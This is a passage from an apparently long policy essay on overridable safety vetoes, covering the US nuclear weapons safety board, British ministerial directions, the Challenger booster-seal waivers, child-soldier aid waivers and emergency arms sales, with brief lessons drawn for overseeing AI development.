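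It is also harder to blame anyone for a vacancy than for an override. The first gap arose under a Democratic president and the second grew under a Republican one, and the Senate's slowness contributed to both. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reported that the White House told Malone in 2025, before the partial government shutdown, that it was interviewing candidates, and that the Board had sent it a list of names. A president who wanted to disable the Board would leave much the same record as one who merely had other priorities.

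### Losing access to information

Before leaving, Summers delegated some of the Board's powers to its staff, including the power to impose reporting requirements. The inspectors also stayed at their posts. Energy Department officials had told GAO that the state of the Board made no difference to their daily dealings with it. In July, Summers (2025) reported to Congress that the department had not denied the Board any information in the previous six months.

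In January the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported delays but still no formal denials. But on 10 March two senior department officials sent the weapons sites a memorandum on the limits of the Board's authority. They told staff not to give the Board draft standards or information about internal deliberations, and to refer any request that might exceed the Board's powers to headquarters before answering it. In April the Board protested in a letter to the energy secretary and attached the memorandum (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

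The memorandum argued that the Board is an advisory agency with authority over defence nuclear facilities only, and that some of its staff had asked for more than the law allowed. The Board replied that the statute gives it access to whatever it considers necessary, with narrow exceptions. The department had taken a similar position in its 2018 order, and Congress had responded by amending the law to limit the secretary's grounds for refusing access. The Board has the better case on the wording of the statute, at least for deliberative information. The amended law forbids the Board to disclose such information publicly, which would make little sense if the department never had to hand it over.

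In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that it was having more trouble getting access than ever before. It listed eight explicit denials in six months. Some covered safety meetings, unredacted reports from the Nevada test site and schedules for experiments with nuclear material there. Another concerned the Pantex plant in Texas, where the department had approved two permanent exemptions from its basic nuclear safety requirements. The Board asked for the technical reviews behind the exemptions, and the NNSA replied that the reviews were for internal use only.

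Without the missing information, the Board could not do some of its work. At Pantex, for example, its staff could not finish reviewing the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be dangerous. In other cases the department acted before answering. The Board's staff had requested, by December 2025, a list of regulations that the department might let expire. The department never sent the list, and in May 2026 it issued a rule adding expiry provisions to several of its regulations. The annual report on the tritium plant, which the Board had demanded because of the 2020 refusal, was due in April and did not arrive either.

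The empty seats seem to have made the Board easier to ignore, but they are not the only reason it was ignored. Some career officials told the Board that the department had not answered certain requests because there was no quorum. The Board replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on one. The March memorandum did not rely on the vacancies, and the 2018 dispute arose when the Board still had a quorum. A government can evidently restrict a safety body's information whether or not its seats are full, but without a quorum the body can no longer respond with a formal recommendation.

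Lee was still the only member in July 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. On the page for its 12 November *Virtual Briefing* (2026), the Arms Control Association criticised the White House for failing to nominate enough members. Eleven days after the briefing, Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) described continuing restrictions at the Nevada site.

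No one knows whether the plants have become more dangerous. In October 2025 Allison Bawden, a GAO director, told Malone that the office had seen no evidence of declining safety during the loss of quorum, but considered a decline a rational concern if the Board lost its power to make recommendations. Serious accidents are so rare that several years without one would prove little. The department is increasing production, with a target of 30 plutonium cores for warheads a year by 2030, while the Board, which Congress created to warn about the risks, cannot issue a warning that the secretary has to answer.

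## Written explanations in British government and company reporting

In Britain, the official who can object to a minister's spending works in the minister's own department, so a government cannot avoid objections by leaving board seats empty. Every department has an accounting officer, normally its permanent secretary (the most senior civil servant), who answers personally to Parliament for how it spends money. If that person is suddenly absent, an acting accounting officer takes over with full powers, and departments should keep a draft appointment letter on file.

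HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook for public spending, requires accounting officers to check significant plans against four standards. If a plan fails one of them, the officer first tries to change it. If that doesn't work and the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer asks for a ministerial direction, a formal written order to proceed. The officer must then carry out the order "without further ado", and the minister is responsible for the decision.

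This is closer to an overridable veto than to comply-or-explain, because the officer should not proceed until the minister gives the order. But the rules set no minimum wait, so a minister can reply the same day.

### The grounds for an objection

| Standard | What the accounting officer asks | Example of a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Is the spending lawful, within budget and authorised by Parliament and the Treasury? | Letting two departments exceed their spending limits during the pandemic |
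| Propriety | Does it meet high standards of public conduct and respect Parliament's control? | Spending ahead of the laws needed for Brexit |
| Value for money | Is it better value for the public purse than the alternatives, including doing nothing? | Requiring train operators in northern England to invest in 120 new vehicles |
| Feasibility | Can the department do it properly and on time? | Introducing T Levels, a new technical qualification, on a faster timetable |

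Most objections have been about value for money. The spending in question has ranged from the vast Asset Protection Scheme for banks in 2009 to £500 for flights to Croatia so that a man could attend the trial of those accused of murdering his son, a British serviceman.

The train case shows why a minister might override an official without disputing the official's analysis. Passengers could have kept using the old trains, so new ones were hard to justify on cost. The transport secretary replied that "uncomfortable and low quality" trains did not fit the government's plans for the northern economy. In its article *One direction* (2015), the Institute for Government, a London think tank, considered this a political judgement that a minister was entitled to make.

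The rules require more explanation from the official than from the minister. An accounting officer has to specify which standard the plan fails, but *Managing Public Money* requires only a written order from the minister. Ministers often give reasons anyway, perhaps because they know that the official's objection will appear beside their reply.

A direction cannot make unlawful spending lawful or improper spending proper. If the government extends the policy or circumstances change, the accounting officer has to consider whether the direction still covers the policy, and should check at suitable stages that the minister still supports it.

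### How directions became public

Ministers kept most early directions secret. Slack (2012), in a history for the magazine Civil Service World, found that only one from the 1970s and about half a dozen from the 1980s had become public. This changed with the case of the Pergau dam in Malaysia.

In 1991 Tim Lankester, who ran Britain's overseas aid agency, objected to paying for the dam because his economists thought it would cost £100 million more than necessary. Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary, found that Margaret Thatcher had promised the money as prime minister in 1988. After consulting her successor, he directed Lankester to proceed. Two years later the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, revealed the direction. A link between Thatcher's promise and an arms deal emerged from the questions that followed. A campaign group then sued the government and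 won, partly because of the expert advice Hurd had overridden. The court ruled the aid unlawful because the project was economically unsound.

Hurd later wrote that it had been a mistake to act so quickly. He thought that if he had called a meeting and sent for the papers, the arms link would have emerged, and lawyers might have noticed the legal problem. Nothing had prevented him from taking longer. A compulsory pause would have helped only if somebody had used it to look through the files. Lankester also said that he should have objected on grounds of propriety as well as cost.

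According to Lankester, the government decided after the scandal to publish directions and tell the head of the National Audit Office about all of them. But publication remained patchy, and some directions stayed secret for years. In 2011 the Treasury required departments to disclose a direction's existence by their next annual accounts. Since then, according to the government's web page *Ministerial Directions*, the presumption has been that departments will publish directions unless they have to stay confidential.

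Under the current rules, the accounting officer promptly sends the objection, the direction and other relevant papers to the head of the National Audit Office, the Treasury and two committees of MPs. One is the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, and the other is the committee that monitors the department. Neither committee can cancel the direction, but the Public Accounts Committee can question the accounting officer in public. The department also publishes the objection and direction letters online, unless secrecy is in the public interest.

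Departments vary in how quickly they publish directions. The transport department released the direction on trains a day after the minister issued it. In *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, Durrant (2021) describes delays of many months, including for a direction on public money for the Garden Bridge, a proposed crossing over the Thames, and argues that political embarrassment does not justify delay.

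### Directions since 1990

The table combines parliamentary answers, press and think-tank counts, and the government's own list.

| Years | Directions |
|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 1, 2, 4, 1 and 0 in successive years |
| 1995–1999 | 5, 0, 2, 5 and 5 in successive years |
| 2000, to July | 1 |
| Rest of 2000 to 2008 | Roughly 15 in total |
| 2009 | 9 |
| 2010 | 5 |
| 2011–2014 | None published |
| 2015 | At least 6 |
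| 2016 | At least 1 |
| 2017 | None published |
| 2018 | 7 |
| 2019 | 5 |
| 2020 | 19 |
| 2021–2022 | No more than 9 in either year |
| 2023–2026 | At least 1 in each year |

The figures for 1990 to 2000 come from a Treasury minister's answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 2000 vol 354 cc482-3W* (2000), part of the official record of Parliament. They may be too low for the early years because, until December 1994, departments had to tell the Treasury only about directions on propriety and regularity, as the prime minister explained in Hansard's *HC Deb 23 February 1999 vol 326 c231W* (1999). Lankester objected to the dam on value for money, so the figure for 1991 may not include the most famous direction. The entry for 2000 to 2008 is Slack's total of 54 over two decades minus the figures for the other years. Counts also differ slightly between sources, with Slack giving five for 1992.

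Durrant puts the average for the decade before 2020 at fewer than three ministerial directions a year. Departments published none in several of those years, but the number rose shortly before the pandemic, when the civil service was preparing for Brexit. Slack suggests that there were no directions after the 2010 election because public spending was falling, so ministers had fewer plans likely to break the rules.

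Directions peaked in 2009 because ministers were rescuing banks and trying to stimulate the economy, and because permanent secretaries expected a change of government and wanted proof that they had objected. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Slack that officials might also ask for more directions if the Public Accounts Committee questioned them more aggressively. A rise in overrides can therefore mean that officials have become more cautious, even if ministers are no more reckless. But a direction protects an official only partly. Lankester had one and still had a hard time before the committee, because its members thought his department had mishandled the dam in other ways.

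### The surge of 2020

Fourteen of the 19 ministerial directions in 2020 concerned Covid-19. They covered emergency support for transport and businesses, and Eat Out to Help Out, a scheme that subsidised restaurant meals. The business secretary issued seven of the 19. Ministers had issued the same number in the five years to mid-2019, 19 in total, according to a Treasury answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2019).

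Many of these directions arose from urgency rather than a quarrel. Ministers wanted to pay businesses before they failed, and officials could not show in time that each scheme was good value. Two departments needed directions to exceed their spending limits in what Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) quotes as "extraordinary circumstances". In such cases, the direction recorded that ministers had knowingly accepted a risk.

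The Institute for Government was concerned that Parliament, which used to examine directions closely because they were unusual, pays less attention to each one when there are many. In the early 2010s, the Public Accounts Committee questioned accounting officers roughly 60 times a year. At that rate, a separate hearing for each direction issued in 2020 would have taken up almost a third of the committee's sessions. These figures make a loss of attention plausible, though the Institute did not measure it.

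Overrides compete for the attention of the same few MPs and journalists, so a minister who issues a direction in a busy month may face less trouble than one who issues the same direction in a quiet year. This erosion is different from the public gradually getting used to overrides, and it should fade once the number of overrides falls.

The number did fall, with no more than nine directions in either 2021 or 2022. Durrant had worried that ministers would make a habit of overriding officials, and the figures don't suggest that they did. However, the fall is only weak evidence that directions had kept their force, because the emergency spending that had produced most of them also ended.

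Directions have become more respectable over time. In the 1970s Tony Benn, a left-wing industry minister, gave directions a bad name by using them to make reluctant officials invest in three workers' cooperatives. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, still called them the "nuclear option". But in 2012 Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, told Slack that he was surprised how rarely officials had asked for them under the previous government, and that ministers should be prepared to defend their decisions. Critics of overridable vetoes could argue that this weakens the check, since an override that ministers regard as ordinary can't deter them much. Defenders could reply that officials are more likely to put an objection in writing if doing so doesn't seem hostile.

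### From objection to collapse: Kids Company

In 2015 Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable children and young people, was running out of money. It had received at least £42 million in central government grants. Ministers at the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, wanted to give it another £3 million to restructure.

Richard Heaton, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, thought the grant was poor value for money and asked for a direction on 26 June. According to *Firm direction* (Freeguard, 2015), the direction came on 29 June and the department published it on 16 July. It was the first Cabinet Office direction that the Institute for Government knew of since at least 1990.

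The government paid the grant at the end of July. Within days, the police were investigating allegations of abuse connected with Kids Company, and donors were withdrawing. The charity closed on 5 August. Shortly before the closure, one of Freeguard's colleagues wrote of a "rapid vindication" of Heaton's request.

In February 2016 a committee of MPs blamed the collapse on serious failures of governance at the charity and criticised the government's handling of it. But the police had found no evidence of a crime. In 2021 a High Court judge refused to ban the trustees from running companies, and concluded that the restructuring would probably have succeeded without the unfounded allegations. Heaton may still have been right that the grant was a poor bet, but the collapse is weaker evidence for that than it seemed in August 2015.

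The procedure created a clear public record that the department's top official had objected, on what ground, and that ministers had decided to pay anyway. But it delayed ministers by only three days, and the payment still went ahead two weeks after the direction was published.

The written objection also came late, after most of the public money was gone. Public Sector Executive's *Civil service failing to hold ministers accountable on spending* (2016) presents Kids Company as an example of waste that more accountable officials could have prevented. That criticism fits the earlier grants better than the last one, to which the responsible official had formally objected.

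### An override that was probably right

During the 2008 financial crisis, Alistair Darling, the chancellor of the exchequer, directed Treasury officials to guarantee British savings in Icelandic banks. Durrant considers this the right decision politically, although the Treasury did not think it was the best use of public money.

The officials' objection and Darling's decision to override it could both have been right. Officials had to ask whether the guarantee was good value compared with the alternatives. Darling also had to consider how savers at other banks would react if people lost their deposits during a panic. Officials could take that danger into account too, but nobody could reliably estimate it in a few days. We can't know what would have happened without the guarantee, so the case for the override rests on judgement. If Darling had been unable to override the objection, he would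 have had to change the officials' minds or the law while savers waited for an answer.

John Denham, who was asked for two of the directions in 2010 as communities secretary, told Slack that democracy requires ministers to be able to decide that civil servants are wrong. One of his directions approved £7.9 million towards renovating Blackpool Tower, and he defended it as securing the future of an important tourist attraction. He also wanted ministers to get fair warning of an objection so that they have time to look into it.

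### Confidential directions

Publishing a direction could sometimes defeat its purpose. Suppose a minister decides to lend money to a struggling company, and the accounting officer objects that the loan is poor value. If the company's creditors read the objection, they might demand immediate payment and cause the collapse the loan was meant to prevent.

In such cases, the accounting officer still sends the papers to the Treasury, the auditors and the two committees, and explains when the need for secrecy should end. In an undated answer on Parallel Parliament, the Treasury lists only the two committees' chairs as recipients in Parliament. A few people outside the government therefore learn of the override and can ask why a department has not published it by the expected date. But they can't use it to rally public opposition while it remains secret.

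The government keeps even the number of confidential directions secret. In February 2026 an MP asked whether ministers had issued any since July 2024, and James Murray, the chief secretary to the Treasury, replied that the government does not publish this information (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026). Disclosing the number would reveal much less than disclosing the letters, although a count that went from zero to one during a banking scare could prompt speculation. An annual figure published a few years late would carry little of that risk.

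Every recent entry in the table is therefore a minimum. If no directions were published in a given year, ministers may have accepted all their officials' objections, or the only override may have been too sensitive to reveal. A secret AGI project would make this problem worse, since confidentiality might be the norm there.

### Warnings that stay private

Even a full list of directions, including the confidential ones, would omit the cases in which the minister backed down, because the government counts an objection only if it ends in an override. In his 1999 answer, the prime minister said that there was no central record of other formal notes of dissent. Nobody can calculate an override rate, because the number of warnings that succeeded is unknown.

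That number may be large. Durrant writes that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn them that a plan is poor value or may not work. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016) accepts that the threat of a direction can prevent bad decisions, and that private discussions probably have an "invisible" good influence, but adds that there is no way to know how systematically this happens. If most of the benefit comes from these discussions, the procedure could have worked very well in a year with few directions.

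A lack of directions could also mean that officials kept quiet, and the National Audit Office found signs of this. Accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because doing so was thought to damage a civil servant's career. Ministers were also seeking more say over who got the top jobs. Two troubled projects, a payment scheme for farmers and a national computer system for the health service, went ahead without a direction despite clear doubts about their value. An official who does insist on a direction may come under pressure. In 2016 the transport department's permanent secretary heard that his demand for a direction on the Garden Bridge was causing "frustration" in the prime minister's office.

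The auditors recommended making officials' assessments available to Parliament and regularly reporting how many there were. MPs also concluded that directions were not working well as a control, and Civil Service World's *Publish accounting officers’ concerns on risky policies, say MPs* reports their call for more openness. Accounting officers must now assess every project in the government's major projects portfolio and publish a summary, although they can delay publication if they think the public interest requires it. They can also publish a summary when a plan is still risky but no minister has issued a direction. These summaries make some concerns public before an override, but they don't show which plans ministers dropped after a private conversation.

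Officials may find it harder to object in future. HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government*, a letter sent to all ministers in September 2026, promised to overcome "administrative frictions" that slow government down. It told ministers they could act despite a high legal risk if they had a tenable legal argument, but insisted that the government would always obey the law. An accounting officer who doubts that a plan is lawful may therefore face a minister who has been officially encouraged to take the risk.

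### Companies that explain themselves

Comply-or-explain is best known from British company reporting, where a company's board must do the explaining. The Financial Reporting Council, a regulator, maintains the UK Corporate Governance Code, which grew out of a 1992 report by a committee led by the businessman Adrian Cadbury. Under the code, a company's chair should not stay beyond nine years after joining the board. A listed company can keep its chair for an eleventh year if it discloses this in its annual report and explains why.

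In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), the economists Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud examined 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004, counting departures from the Code and reading the explanations for them. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the Code often gave standard wording that would fit almost any company, and some gave no explanation.

The problem persisted, and in 2021 the Financial Reporting Council published guidance on writing better explanations. The Council asked companies to describe their circumstances, give a convincing reason for the departure, address any risks it created and say when they expected to comply. A company that writes only that its board "considers the arrangement appropriate" does none of this.

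Companies can easily write boilerplate because nobody inside them has to write down the opposing case. The board that departs from the Code also writes the explanation, and it can copy the paragraph the following year. Shareholders can object or sell, but those who are happy with the company's profits have little reason to study its explanation of the chair's tenure. A minister who issues a direction, by contrast, is answering a named official who has identified a particular fault, and both their letters go to a committee that can call witnesses. The minister can still reply vaguely, but readers can compare the reply with the objection and see what it leaves out.

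Higher compliance is also ambiguous. Some companies may have complied because the Code's advice was good, and others because complying was easier than explaining a sensible exception. The antibiotic prompt could similarly discourage a doctor who has a good reason to prescribe.

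## Waivers that became routine

British ministers issued far fewer directions once the emergency of 2020 had passed, but officials elsewhere have kept overriding a single rule for years. Four such cases, from spaceflight, military aid, arms sales and Canadian constitutional law, are among the best places to look for the erosion that critics of an overridable veto predict.

Erosion is only one possible reason for frequent overrides. If officials have learned that they can disregard a rule with few consequences, they are likely to override it in cases no more urgent than the ones they used to leave alone. If circumstances have changed, overrides should rise and fall with events. The rule may also be badly written and cover many cases where a sensible official would override it, or legislators may have passed it only because someone could waive it. In either of these last two cases, the override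 rate should be high from the start, and there would be little restraint to erode.

These records are well known because the overrides were frequent or ended badly. They can help explain how a safety veto weakens, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### The shuttle's booster seals

Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets had a casing of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas, the second as a backup for the first. In a 1977 pressure test, engineers found that the joints opened slightly when they should have closed, which could leave the backup ring loose. John Miller, a branch chief at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, signed a memo in 1978 warning of "catastrophic failure" and another in 1979 calling the contractor's position "completely unacceptable". The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger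 accident, found no reply to either memo.

NASA required most shuttle systems to be able to survive a failure and still end the mission safely. In December 1982, managers at Marshall accepted that they could not rely on the joint's backup ring, so the joint needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other officials told investigators that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

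The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it began to damage them, engineers calculated that it could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches. NASA relied on that small margin to keep flying. In June 1985, engineers took apart a booster from an April flight and found that one ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The backup ring had held, but gas had eroded it too.

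In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a serious open problem counted as a constraint until engineers had fixed it or had sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy also had the power to waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row.

| Flight | Launch date | Seal damage found afterwards |
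|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Signs of heat on a nozzle seal |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | Erosion in two places on a nozzle seal |
| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | None |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | Erosion of a nozzle seal, and gas past two seals between casing segments |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Erosion of both nozzle seals, and gas past one of them |
| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | Erosion of a nozzle seal and a casing seal, and gas past the other nozzle seal |

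NASA had blamed the April failure on a leak test whose pressure was too low to reveal a faulty seal, so it raised the pressure on later flights. But the stronger test blew more holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which let hot gas through. The share of flights with damaged nozzle seals rose from 56% to 88% after the change. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure the seals worked at launch.

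Mulloy both imposed the constraint and waived it, so he did not have to persuade anyone else. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but the officials who approved launches knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers, as the Rogers Commission established from their testimony.

The seventh flight, Challenger's in January 1986, took off without even a recorded waiver. In December 1985 someone at Marshall had asked Thiokol to help close long-open problems. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, proposed closing the seal problem, although a team there was still trying to solve it. When the commissioners asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The problem was marked closed in Marshall's tracking system on 23 January, five days before the launch, which Mulloy later called an error.

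### An objection that the objectors withdrew

The forecast for Challenger's launch was much colder than for any earlier flight. The evening before, engineers at the contractor, Thiokol, advised NASA not to launch with the seals below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the seals had flown. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

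Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, as long as it stood by its objection. Its managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Arnold Thompson and Roger Boisjoly, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching.

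Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was safe to fly. That night, its managers had tried to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. Boisjoly had no figures for how much worse the cold would make the seals.

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the 53-degree recommendation. At five that morning, Mulloy had told the director of Marshall only that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the matter had been resolved.

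Thiokol withdrew its objection under pressure from NASA, so nobody at NASA had to override it. A president who wanted to avoid a public override could put similar pressure on a safety board, and the record would then show that everyone had agreed. The board could make this harder by publishing its first refusal before the president's staff discussed it with the members.

The constraint also applied only to the joint between the casing and the nozzle, but the joint that failed was between two segments of the casing. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why Mulloy had not put a constraint on both, since the April damage had cast doubt on the analysis for both. Still, if the constraint had kept the shuttle on the ground until engineers fixed the nozzle joint, it would probably have prevented the Challenger launch.

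### The normalization of deviance

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks apparently because they had "got away with it last time". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose to study the Challenger disaster because she believed NASA had broken its own rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls finding in the archives that the supposed violations had followed NASA's procedures. The engineers who opposed the launch had also helped write the earlier assessments that the seals were an acceptable risk.

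Vaughan found the same sequence in launch after launch. Engineers noticed unexpected damage, treated it as a possible sign of danger, then analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable. When the next flight returned safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting the same damage, and later slightly more damage. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

The warnings were easy to misread at the time. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that some were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because the damage seemed to have an unusual cause unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted. Senior managers also saw less of the evidence, since arguments that took a day at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at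 the highest.

Vaughan and the Rogers Commission disagree about what Mulloy's waivers meant. The commissioners took a launch constraint to be a ban on flying, which Mulloy had disregarded. According to Vaughan, a constraint only required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of that review. The 1980 letter supports Vaughan, since it let a launch proceed if engineers had a good enough reason. But the Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any briefing document for the flight reviews, so if the purpose was closer scrutiny, the senior reviewers had no chance to provide it.

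This is the clearest of the four cases of learned disregard, though the engineers learned to believe that the damage was harmless more than they learned to ignore the rule. NASA was also launching more often, with five shuttle flights in 1984 and nine in 1985, and a booster manager told Vaughan, "We were just getting buried under all this stuff." The constraint was also badly designed, because the manager responsible for keeping the boosters flying could waive it without telling anyone more senior.

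AI developers could fall into the same pattern. If a model behaves strangely in tests but does no harm in use, the next model that behaves the same way will probably seem less worrying, particularly to people who think they have explained the first case. An outside board might be slower to get used to such behaviour, unless it relied on the developers for its analysis, as NASA's reviewers did.

NASA changed its procedures after the accident, but the pattern returned. Insulating foam had been striking the shuttle for years before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Vaughan, who worked on that investigation, writes that NASA had set up a new safety office without the direct authority that the Rogers Commission wanted. The safety staff at each NASA centre still got their money from the activities they oversaw. Other reforms took effect but were undone over the years, partly by the budget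 decisions of the White House and Congress.

### Military aid to governments that use child soldiers

Under the Child Soldiers Prevention Act of 2008, the State Department publishes a yearly list of governments that recruit child soldiers or support armed groups that do. The United States may not give these governments certain kinds of military aid or license companies to sell them military equipment. The president can waive the ban for any country, in full or in part, by deciding that a waiver is in the national interest. An amendment requires a yearly public report explaining every waiver, according to Inkstick's *A Record Number of Countries Are Using Child Soldiers*.

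The Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, tracks the waivers using public government documents. Its *Data and Trends* estimates that presidents waived the ban on more than $7 billion in arms sales and military assistance over 14 years, about 97% of everything the law covered. This implies that the law blocked only about $220 million.

| Period or year | What happened |
|---|---|
| First five years | The government authorised nearly $1 billion in arms sales and aid despite the law |
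| To 2017 | It had withheld about $61 million, roughly 5% of military assistance |
| 2019 | Seven countries received full or partial waivers |
| 2022 | A record number of countries received no waiver |
| First 14 years | Presidents had waived the ban on about 97% of sales and aid by value |

The first figure comes from the Stimson Center's *U.S. Child Soldiers Prevention Act*, and the second from a later article from the center. Common Dreams' *For 9th Straight Year, US Grants Waivers to Countries* (2019) lists the seven countries as Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iraq, Mali, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen.

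Presidents waived most of the ban from the beginning, so its force could not have declined much. The share withheld seems to have fallen from 5% to 3%, but the first figure covers military assistance and the second includes arms sales, so even this small decline may not be real. The sums waived could have grown simply because listed countries were buying more expensive weapons.

The 2022 decision is also evidence against a steady erosion of the ban. Air Force Times' *US cuts military funding to 7 countries for use of child soldiers* (2022) reports that President Biden let the ban take full effect on more countries than any previous president. Yet governments that used child soldiers were still due to receive more than $230 million in military funding. Critics and defenders could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the decision, depending on whether they count dollars or countries.

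Waivers probably depended mostly on how much the United States wanted to work with a government. Somalia, a partner against Islamist militants, received one ten years in a row. According to the Stimson Center's *CSPA Implementation Tracker*, Mali received waivers in 2017, 2018 and 2019, only a partial one in 2021, after its army had seized power, and none in the other four years it was listed. If presidents enforce the ban mainly against governments they have little use for, it does little to change what they do.

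Even so, the law may have done some good. Common Dreams (2022) contrasts the usual waivers with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the United Nations documented only a handful of cases of recruitment by government forces over the following decade. A ban that presidents rarely enforce can still worry a government that isn't sure of getting a waiver, though Somalia had no reason to worry by its tenth waiver.

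These figures don't show whether Congress would have passed the law without the waiver. But legislators saw presidents waive most of the ban year after year, and they asked for better reports rather than removing the power or limiting how often a president could use it. This suggests that many of them were content to condemn the use of child soldiers without ending military partnerships.

The government has also missed its deadlines. The Stimson Center notes that the 2025 list came out on 19 February 2026, nearly eight months late. The waiver decisions were due by the end of September 2025 but appeared in March 2026, in the State Department's *Determination and Certification With Respect to the Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2026). The secretary of state made them under authority that the president had delegated in August 2025. Publishing the list late presumably lets a government put off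 the ban without waiving it, and delegation separates the president from the decision.

### Emergency arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act gives Congress time to object before the government completes a large arms sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), the notice period is 30 days for sales of major equipment worth at least $14 million or of other defence articles and services worth at least $50 million. It is 15 days for some close allies, including Israel.

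The president or the secretary of state can skip this review by certifying that an emergency requires an immediate sale in the interests of national security. They must give a detailed justification that describes the emergency and discusses the security interests involved, but the Act does not define an emergency.

In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited threats from Iran to push through 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8.1 billion. Members of both parties objected, and Congress passed three resolutions against the sales. President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The State Department's inspector general later found that Pompeo had followed the Act's procedure, but did not assess whether there had been an emergency, because the Act does not define the term.

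The table shows this and later uses. Where two figures appear for one use, reporters and legislators gave different totals.

| Date | Buyers | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Jordan | About $8.1 billion |
| December 2023, twice | Israel | More than $250 million |
| Early 2025 | Israel | About $4 billion |
| 6 March 2026 | Israel | Nearly $660 million |
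| Later in March 2026 | United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Jordan | $16.5 billion, or more than $23 billion |
| May 2026 | Israel, United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait | $8.6 billion, or more than $25 billion |

When the Biden administration used the emergency power for tank and artillery shells in 2023, Stimson Center's *Emergency Declaration for Arms Transfers to Israel* called it "rarely used" at the time. The next administration used it for a much larger sale in 2025. That sale included 35,529 bombs of 2,000 pounds each, according to Arms Control Association's *Rubio Bypasses Congress on Israel Arms Sale* (2025). The administration made three more declarations within about three months in 2026, during the war with Iran.

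The war is an obvious reason for the increase in 2026, since a government at war can be expected to use its emergency powers more often. Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the buyers as "partners currently under attack by Iran" in the certification for the Gulf states.

But the war does not explain every sale. Responsible Statecraft points out that in many cases nobody had built the weapons yet, so waiting a few weeks for Congress would have made little difference to the fighting. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that only one of the sales in the May declaration included weapons that were ready to export. Meeks opposes the administration, but his claim is one of fact, which officials could refute by naming another such sale. In the committee Democrats' statement,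 he called the declaration an abuse of authority.

An emergency declaration also lets an administration skip the informal stage before the official notice, when senior committee members can hold up a sale for months by asking questions. Most of the Gulf sales had not reached even that stage, according to the New York Times reporting in Hoodline's *Rubio slams emergency button to rush 23 billion Gulf arms deal* (2026). This informal delay may have restrained administrations more than Congress's official power to object did. A president can veto a resolution against a sale, and Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* notes that Congress has never blocked a sale with such a resolution.

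If so, the emergency power was always a weak point in the rule, but officials did not use it routinely at first. The change since 2019 fits learned disregard better than the child-soldier waivers do. Pompeo's certification caused a fight in Congress, yet the sales went ahead and the inspector general found no breach of procedure. Later secretaries of state could see that the political damage was bearable. The war makes it hard to tell whether they would otherwise have used the power as often. We can test for learned disregard by seeing whether the declarations stop when the fighting does.

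Even if a rival's progress in AI were a real emergency, it would not make every training run urgent. An override rule requiring evidence that a particular run could not wait 30 days would be harder to satisfy than one requiring only that an emergency exist.

### Canada's notwithstanding clause

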